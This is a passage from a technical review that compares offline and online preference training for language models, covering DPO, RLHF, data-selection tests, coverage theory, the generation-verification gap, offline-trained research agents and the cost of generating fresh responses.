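| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
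| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with RLHF, gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback at every stage. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with UltraFeedback at every stage, and a first round on their own responses made them worse. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best with UltraFeedback first and its own responses second, an order that beat two rounds on its own responses by 14 points.

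The Zephyr and Llama results provide most of the evidence, because many of the differences for Phi-2 and Pythia could be noise. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts counted as either a win or a loss, a win rate of 6% would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model seldom writes responses the judge would rate highly, so it learns little about the judge's preferences from comparing its own responses and needs varied pairs from elsewhere. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model already writes some good responses and gains most from high-quality pairs, which it can now supply itself.

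They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, whose responses all came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and so were off-policy for Zephyr. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 59% of the time after correcting for length, but the two responses in each pair were much more alike than in UltraFeedback. When used in the first round of training, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate only to 13.5%, about the same as training on Zephyr's own responses did. When used in a second round after UltraFeedback, they raised it from 20.8% to 29.3%. Training on more UltraFeedback data in the second round raised it to 23.8%, and training on Zephyr's own responses raised it to 33.3%.

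The better responses were therefore less useful as training data at first. It is less clear whether diversity is the reason. Sun and colleagues measured diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, which indicates how much those responses differ, not how wide a range the whole dataset covers. In their first stage, a model may simply need pairs with an obvious contrast.

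### A test for choosing the data

The two-stage account is useful only if a developer can tell which stage a model is in. Sun and colleagues start from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, defined so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes a response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so one extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely. The better data source is then the one whose ranking of responses by probability is closer to that of $\pi_G$.

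Nobody can compute the probability that UltraFeedback's mixture of authors would give to a response. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. A source then ranks a mixed pair correctly exactly when its own response is the better one, and the whole comparison reduces to counting wins:

1. Take 2,000 prompts that have two responses each in the fixed dataset.
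2. Have the current model write two responses to each prompt.
3. Compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's, using the preference model. This makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons, train on its own responses. Otherwise, train on the dataset.

The estimated cost is 3.2% of one training epoch. Llama's responses won 62% of comparisons at the start and Phi-2's won 23%, which is consistent with the data that suited each model. Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback. This increase explains Zephyr's best training order, because the first round taught it to write responses worth comparing and the second round used them.

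The test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, covering five models with three starting points each, although the margin was below one point in at least four of them. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its share was 58%, so the test favoured its own responses again, but training on them took Zephyr only to 19.2%, compared with 22.2% for UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of the time against UltraFeedback's in a separate length-controlled comparison. If so, PairRM had overrated them, and the test's reliability is limited by that of its preference model.

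The test also failed to predict a sharp drop in performance. With the SLiC loss instead of DPO, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on its own responses after a round on UltraFeedback, even though those responses had won 66% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues suggest the loss may be responsible but do not establish why.

### The quality of the preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of a preference dataset depends far more on the preferred responses than on the rejected ones. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 and ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model. Then they varied either the preferred or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after training on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, compared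 with 12.7% for the SFT checkpoint.

| Best response preferred, paired with | Win rate | Worst response rejected, paired with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | Best | 36.5% |
| Low | 34.5% | High | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | Medium | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | Low | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected one. In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses the same and widened the reward gap by choosing worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

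Their theory points the same way. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses in the data and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Given a pair of responses $a$ and $b$, the probability that $a$ is the preferred one is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a \mid x)}{\pi_l(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b \mid x)}{\pi_l(b \mid x)}\right)$$

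DPO predicts this probability as $\sigma(\beta[h(a) - h(b)])$, and its loss is lowest when the two agree. So $\beta h(y)$ must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, which gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel, so the policy reproduces $\pi_w$, the distribution of preferred responses. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that the quality of the preferred responses limits how good the policy can be.

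However, the ceiling is not strict at commonly used values of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has one good and one mediocre response, and the good one makes up 60% of preferred responses, 40% of rejected responses and 40% of the reference model's output. The trained policy gives the good response 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO can therefore do better than the average preferred response, but only by favouring kinds of response that the data contain.

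*Olmo 3* found that DPO needed a large difference in quality within each pair, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. It also reports that further supervised fine-tuning on responses from Qwen 3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, whereas DPO on the same responses, paired with much weaker ones, made it better. The models' different starting points may explain the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' model still had much to learn by imitation, since supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone took it from 12.7% to 35.8%. The Olmo 3 model had already learned what it could by imitating responses of that quality, so it could learn only from the contrast between better and worse responses.

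### Adding some of the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues also tried a partly online method, in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. They show that this is close to plain supervised fine-tuning. Early in training, the DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with nearly equal weight. For responses drawn from the policy itself, the second push averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

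$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

Only the push towards the preferred responses and a weaker pull towards the reference model remain. In the experiment, this method scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 36.5% for ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. The result doesn't apply to the usual online loop, where the preferred response is also fresh.

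Using a small share of the model's own responses as rejected responses did help. With good preferred responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the model's own responses made up 10% of the data, and to 39.2% at 20%. With poor preferred responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4% at the same shares. At least on this benchmark, good fixed data worked better with some on-policy data than alone. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the model trained on the mixture with good preferred responses scored about two points lower than the model trained on fixed data alone.

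### Research agents

Fresh responses are especially expensive for research agents, models that answer a question by repeatedly searching the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with online reinforcement learning. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees alone, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate search costs of more than $2,900 for WebExplorer, another agent of that size, and more than $4,300 for DeepDive.

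They built their agent, OffSeeker, from Qwen3-8B without online training. They first trained it on 33,000 recorded research sessions by stronger models. The SFT model then attempted each task several times, and a judge scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table compares OffSeeker with two agents that were trained online and shows the percentage of questions each answered correctly on the first attempt.

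| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B | WebSailor-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 25.5 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 | – |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 | – |

OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three, including both versions of BrowseComp, which test the ability to find obscure facts. It roughly matched an agent four times its size. Most of its ability came from supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points.

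These agents also learned from different data, so the table can't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. Scores before and after reinforcement learning for other agents suggest that the benefit varies. On BrowseComp-ZH, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search cost at zero, which leaves out the searches used to build its dataset. At their price of $1 per thousand searches, 33,000 sessions of about 11 tool calls each would cost at most about $370, not counting discarded attempts. Anyone who reuses the published data avoids that cost.

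### Fixed data in current open models

Several openly documented models of 2025 and 2026 still have a fixed-data preference stage, usually alongside training on their own responses. *Olmo 3* places this stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score from 66.2% to 70.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8% to 81.9% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. It lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9% to 80.6%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0%. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

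*Thomson* (2026) also applies DPO before reinforcement learning, because DPO prepares the policy "at substantially lower cost". *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) applies DPO last, after reinforcement learning, using only about 1,000 pairs.

| Recipe | Source of the preference pairs | Training on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | Qwen 3 32B and a much weaker model | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
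| Xu and colleagues, 70B model | 24 models of 0.5 to 675 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning before, online DPO afterwards |
| *Thomson* | A broad mixture, then synthetic research tasks | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
| *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* | The model itself | Reinforcement learning before |
| Zhou and colleagues | The model itself, after SFT | None beyond the pairs |

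Other developers have dropped the offline stage. *Ministral 3* (2026) goes straight from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to online DPO, which its developers found significantly better than the offline version. Xu and colleagues compared the two on their 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. Offline DPO left the IFEval score at about 80%, while online DPO raised it to 86.1%.

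Their 70-billion-parameter model, however, gave short and brittle responses when it went straight from reinforcement learning to online DPO. Adding a round of offline DPO between the two solved the problem. Responses averaged 253 tokens after reinforcement learning, and the two preference stages brought the average back to 495. One possible reason is that a model that writes only short responses can't provide longer ones for comparison, so they must first come from other models. That would resemble Zephyr's case, although the 70-billion-parameter model was far more capable.

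### How offline the data really is

Supporters of online training can reply that some of these successes depend on the model's own responses. OffSeeker's preference pairs came from the SFT model that DPO then trained, so they were on-policy at the first update and became outdated only as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues' on-policy pairs became outdated in the same way, because they stayed fixed throughout each round. Their experiment therefore tests whether it matters which model wrote the responses, but gives little evidence about how often a model should write new ones.

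In *Olmo 3* and the offline stage of Xu and colleagues, other models wrote every response and DPO still helped. The reply does not cover these cases. But both recipes also train the model on its own responses afterwards, as did Zephyr's best run.

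## Why online training could help: coverage, new labels and simple verifiers

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the online arm did better than the offline arm even though it had no extra human judgements. Its labels came from a model fitted to the same pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why this is surprising. By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never create it. So neither the reward model's scores nor new samples from the policy can add information about people's preferences that the pairs lack.

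Researchers have proposed several explanations for why online training could help. Fresh responses may keep the policy close to what the data cover, or they may yield more informative labels. It may also be easier to learn to recognise a good response than to write one.

### When the two methods reach the same optimum

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy's log-probabilities. To keep the formula short, leave out the reference model and instead reward the policy for its entropy $H(\pi)$, the average of $-\log \pi$ over its responses, which is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. If $\hat r$ is the reward model that best fits the pairs, then

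$$\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w \mid x)-\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]+H(\pi)$$

The left side is offline training on the pairs, and the right side is online training against the reward model. The best offline policy, $\hat\pi$, minimises the same loss as $\hat r$ over the same set of functions, so $\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y \mid x)$. The right side becomes the average of $\log\hat\pi - \log\pi$ over responses sampled from $\pi$, which is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$. Its maximum is zero, at $\pi = \hat\pi$.

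Under a second theorem, which includes the reference model, RLHF is equivalent to DPO if the policy can represent the best solution to the DPO loss. Both theorems hold for any number of pairs, but they assume that training finds an exact optimum. With few pairs, many policies can fit the data equally well. The two methods then share a set of optima, and the theorems don't determine which optimum a training run will reach.

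*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data when the policy, the reward model or both are too limited to represent their ideal solutions. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO can't always close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO do equally well, but online DPO can beat both. However, the analysis gives online DPO true preference labels for its new samples, which ordinary RLHF doesn't get.

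In practice, online training beat offline training even when Swamy and colleagues matched the theorems' assumptions as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation data, starting the policy and the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and training both on the same pairs. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version scored 10 to 12 points higher than the offline one, whether they used all the preference data or only a fraction of it.

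This version is less online than Tang and colleagues' because it samples only once, from the policy at the start of the round. The offline pairs came from various other models, so the two versions also differed in the source of their summaries and probably in how similar the summaries in each pair were.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that another policy would give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the reference model wrote the data and measures coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If a policy gives some response 20% of the time and the reference model gives it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 200. A learned reward that is accurate on average over the data can then have an average squared error 200 times larger on the policy's responses than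 on the data.

Global coverage means that one number, $C_{\text{glo}}$, bounds this ratio for every policy. This is a demanding condition for language models. If every policy is allowed, one of them always gives the response that the reference model is least likely to give, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens.

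Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee any level of performance. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model only produces the first two. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the rewards DPO learns for those two are each 0.01 too low. Each of the two then gets $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of its ideal probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, however bad it is. The mistake doesn't change the DPO loss, because the two errors cancel. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, since the policy can now produce a response that the reference model never does. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

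RLHF needs only local coverage, a bound on the ratio of a policy's response probabilities to the reference model's, for policies within some KL divergence of that model. It samples from the policy during training, so it can measure the divergence and penalise it on any response the policy generates, whereas DPO's penalty acts only on responses in the data. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, or 20 for scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. Local coverage can still be poor, because a policy within that limit can make a rare response exponentially more likely.

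Sampling for this purpose requires no new labels. Song and colleagues use this in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which repeats these steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of pairs from the fixed dataset.
2. Sample responses from the current policy, without labelling them.
3. Use these responses to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.
4. Update the policy to lower both the loss and the divergence.

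The table shows the results on TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge and standard deviations over three runs in parentheses.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, while HyPO raised it to 30.7%. Fresh responses can therefore help even when nobody judges them. However, HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar set-up, so controlling the divergence probably explains only part of the advantage of online training.

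Moving probability to responses outside the data can also be helpful. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the policy's probabilities depend on a weighted sum of these features. Suppose all three start with equal probability and the data contain only a preference for the second over the first. Training lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. With weights of −1 and 1, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%, so both responses in the data have become less likely and the unseen third has become more likely. If the third is the best response, the model has generalised correctly. DPO can do this when responses share features that relate to quality. Without shared features, the lost probability may go to bad responses.

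### How each round improves the data for the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* examines how it changes over several rounds of online DPO, each with new labels that reflect true preferences. As the policy approaches the target policy, its responses contain more of the variation useful for learning the target, so the next batch is more informative.

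The analysis covers policies whose log-probabilities equal the starting model's plus a weighted sum of response features, up to a constant for each prompt. Its coverage constant $C$ compares how much these features vary under the target policy and under the policy that generates the data. If the current policy's weights are a distance $r$ from the target's, then after a round with $n$ labels the new squared distance is roughly proportional to $C(r)/n$. $C(r)$ can be as high as $e^{2r}$, so it can fall very quickly as the distance shrinks.

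Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, each round has 1,000 labels, and the constant of proportionality is 1. If training starts at a distance of 3.45, where $C$ is about 1,000, three rounds go as follows.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 1.2 | 0.034 |

An offline learner that also had 3,000 labels, all on the starting policy's responses, would still be at a distance of 0.58. It would need more than 800,000 labels to reach 0.034.

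The paper proves that in the worst case any offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach a target distance of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the constant at the start. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10 million labels. The corresponding term for on-policy DPO is $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 4,600 for the same values, because each round shrinks the distance by at least a constant factor.

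This comparison exaggerates the saving. Even with perfect coverage, a small batch can't estimate the weights precisely, and in the example above further rounds of 1,000 labels would never bring the distance much below 0.03. The full on-policy bound therefore has a second term, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible starting distance, and the larger of the two terms determines the total. Since $C$ is at most $e^{2R}$, a value of 1,000 requires $R$ to be at least 3.45, which makes the second term about 119,000. By these bounds, on-policy training needs about 80 times fewer labels than offline training, not 2,000 times fewer. The bounds also ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirements grow but can't predict how many labels a real model needs.

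The same paper shows that a well-chosen fixed set of pairs could remove the dependence on coverage. Its method borrows from optimal experimental design, the study of where to take measurements so that the worst prediction is as accurate as possible. For example, the best design for fitting a straight line between −1 and 1 takes half the measurements at each end, and spreading them evenly would double the variance of the worst prediction. The preference version first finds the mix of responses to each prompt that minimises the worst-case uncertainty about any response, then decides how often to use each prompt. Half of each training batch comes from this fixed design and half from the current policy.

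With this sampler, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels needed grows as $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. The result supports combining fixed and fresh data in theory, but applying it to a language model would require suitable features and a separate calculation for every prompt. The paper's experiments test ordinary on-policy training instead.

In the first experiment, Pythia-1.4B trained on TL;DR for five rounds, with a larger Pythia reward model as the labeller. The offline version trained for five passes over the first round's pairs. It levelled off early and got worse after the first pass, while the on-policy version kept improving. In the second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes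 of offline DPO.

These results fit the theory if the reward model's judgements are treated as the true preferences. But on TL;DR, the on-policy version was also trained on five times as many labelled pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data. A fairer test would give the offline version the same number of new pairs, generated by the starting policy.

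Changing the reference model between rounds, as Chen and colleagues did, can also affect the comparison. REBEL, which trains the policy to match differences in reward, also changes its reference model between rounds, so each round applies the full effect of the reward again. If two responses start out equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a penalty strength of 1, the better one has a probability of 73% after one round and 99.3% after five. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the repeated reward was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

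### The explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

Coverage is one of several explanations that Swamy and colleagues consider insufficient. They accept that failing to control the KL divergence hurts DPO, but point out that adding a KL penalty doesn't fully close the gap between offline and online training, and that some offline methods do well with no explicit penalty. They also used the same form of regularisation in both versions of their experiment.

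Tang and colleagues concluded that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how such responses help, since a reward model trained on the old labels scores them. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the policy.

Extra samples might still make the optimum easier to find, even if the original data already determine it. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data, but the win rate barely changed.

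Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the SFT policy wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the winners. They trained a policy on it with offline DPO, sampled new responses from that policy and ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same labels. Another round of DPO on these responses still raised the win rate, so the online gain didn't depend on varied data.

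Swamy and colleagues found that reward models also generalise better to unfamiliar responses. An ordinary reward model picked the best of many samples more reliably than the reward implied by a DPO policy, even though both started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs. The reward model was also more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, so unfamiliar responses can't be the whole reason for its advantage.

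### Recognising a good response may be easier than writing one

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is a generation-verification gap. On many tasks, a verifier, which judges answers, can be much simpler than a generator, which produces them. For example, a maze verifier only needs to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a generator has to choose the right direction at every junction. A few comparisons between complete routes may be enough to teach the checking rule, but they don't show the right turn at junctions that none of the routes reached.

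Swamy and colleagues propose that online training first finds a simple reward model (a verifier) that fits the pairs, then finds a policy (a generator) that does well under it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward. Restricting offline training to the same smaller set would again lead both methods to the same solution, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this except by training a reward model first.

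This seems to conflict with the theorem's assumption that reward models and policies represent the same functions. However, neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they can represent complicated ones. Converting a reward into a policy is also hard. To choose the next token, a policy has to take account of every possible continuation:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,\,a} e^{r(y)}$$

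Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but DPO fits the policy's token probabilities to the preference pairs, so it has to learn the result of this sum from the data.

Shi and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce it to about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second figure is about 14 times smaller. This advantage requires a training method biased towards solutions with few features, and ordinary reward model training has that bias only to the extent that neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

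### Removing the gap between verifying and generating

If this explanation is correct, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first checked that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better.

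They then limited summaries to two words, which makes writing them much simpler because the policy has few tokens to plan ahead for. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of online DPO after offline DPO improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

In a second test, they made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the true reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. Judging this reward perfectly requires the human summary for every post, and a model that had learned those summaries could write them out itself. The online round brought no improvement, even though the policy had not reached its limit, since another pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly.

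Both results match the predictions, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and Song and colleagues' theory also implies a smaller gap in that case. In the ROUGE-L test, the learned reward model may have been inaccurate. Guo and colleagues' experiments with small labellers had shown that online training loses its advantage when the labeller is poor. A more specific test would make judging harder without making the labels less accurate, or make writing easier without improving coverage.

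Part of the supporting evidence is also disputed. Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of DPO's implied rewards to the difficulty of learning a generator. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a DPO policy can rank correct answers above wrong ones without being able to generate correct answers. Its probability relative to the reference model only has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 1 requires raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If that probability starts at $10^{-30}$, the policy will still almost never give a correct answer.

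Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a graph theory task: finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia-1B's implied reward identified the valid one in 99.3% of test pairs, versus 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But the same model generated no valid routes.

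They attribute the lower accuracy to DPO's reliance on particular words. They trained models to prefer statements of agreement over disagreement, then paraphrased the statements. Ordinary reward models still classified every pair correctly, while DPO's implied rewards were correct only about 2% of the time. On the UltraFeedback test set, ordinary reward models were right 75% of the time and implied rewards 65%. When the test moved from general chat to mathematics and code, however, implied rewards did better, at 72% against 62% for ordinary reward models.

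Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap could still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but their results mean that the difference in accuracy can't count as evidence for that explanation. They also offer another reason for online training to help, which is that a reward model that depends less on exact wording will label newly written responses more reliably.

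### New responses and new labels

Coverage improvement and simple verifiers explain different training set-ups. The proofs in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* assume that true labels arrive in every round, so online training collects new information about preferences. In the experiments of Swamy and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, a model trained on the old labels scores the new responses. Coverage improvement therefore can't explain why online training helps when nobody provides new judgements, although it may describe what happens when people or a strong judge label each round.

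One experiment could measure each contribution separately by giving every arm the same number of true labels and the same loss, and changing one thing at a time.

| Arm | Who writes the training responses | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | The starting policy | True labels, collected once |
| B | The starting policy | A reward model fitted to arm A's labels |
| C | The current policy | The same reward model |
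| D | The current policy | A reward model refitted as true labels arrive in stages |

If learning a simple verifier is enough, B should already beat A. If C beats B, fresh responses help even without new judgements. If D beats C, it helps to collect judgements on the current policy's responses.

Swamy and colleagues' narrow dataset allows a version of the first two comparisons. When the SFT policy had written the original responses, training on new samples from that policy, labelled by a reward model, gave about the same win rate as offline DPO on GPT-4o's own labels. The win rate improved only when the samples came from the policy that offline DPO had already trained. This suggests that a verifier is useful only with responses from a more advanced policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the second round also involved more training and measured the KL penalty from the new policy.

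Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, come close to comparing C with D. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 preference labels, which came from a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, that simulated human raters. All their methods sampled from the current policy during policy training, but in what they call offline RLHF, every labelled pair came from the starting policy. In periodic RLHF, the pairs came from the latest policy. After every 25,600 labels, they retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far.

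Periodic RLHF did much better with the same number of labels, which supports the claim that labels are more useful when they concern the current policy's responses. A reward model still helped. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from new labels, the best result was somewhat better than offline RLHF but well short of their online method with a reward model. Their largest reported reduction in labels, more than tenfold, came from a version that also chose which pairs to label. The simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so their preferences were easier for a reward model to learn than real people's would be.

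### Why order matters

Neither the coverage explanation nor the verifier explanation easily explains the result of Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data test. They trained a policy on all the data from an online run, in random order, and it mostly did little better than a policy trained on the original pairs. The data included responses from late in the run, which should be the most informative according to the theory of coverage improvement. That theory assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which doesn't depend on the order of the data.

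The record also contained the reward model's labels for every fresh response, so the shuffled run had the verifier's judgements too. The same samples and the same kind of updates gave different results in a different order, although Swamy and colleagues had doubted that online samples could make training easier for the same optimiser. Their experiments could not detect an effect of order, because they sampled all the responses for a round at once.

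Song and colleagues' theory fits the result better, because even with a wider dataset DPO can't control responses outside it, whereas an online run can correct them. The order of the data also stopped mattering when Tang and colleagues used a loss that only raised the probability of preferred responses. Up-to-date responses may therefore help mainly when training also lowers the probability of rejected ones.

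## What fresh responses cost, and why generation is hard to parallelise

To keep responses up to date, a developer has to generate new ones throughout training, and in most online runs this takes longer than updating the model. The developer can generate responses to thousands of prompts at once. But the tokens within each response have to be generated one after another, and in a strictly on-policy run the next batch can't start until the policy has been updated.

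### One token at a time

A language model has to generate the tokens of a response one at a time, in order. For every token, the hardware has to read all the model's parameters from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic with them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) common in 2024 experiments, reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second. Each token therefore takes at least 7 milliseconds, and a response of 512 tokens at least 3.6 seconds. At the chip's top speed, the arithmetic for one token would take less than 0.05 milliseconds, so the chip spends over 99% of the time waiting for data from memory.

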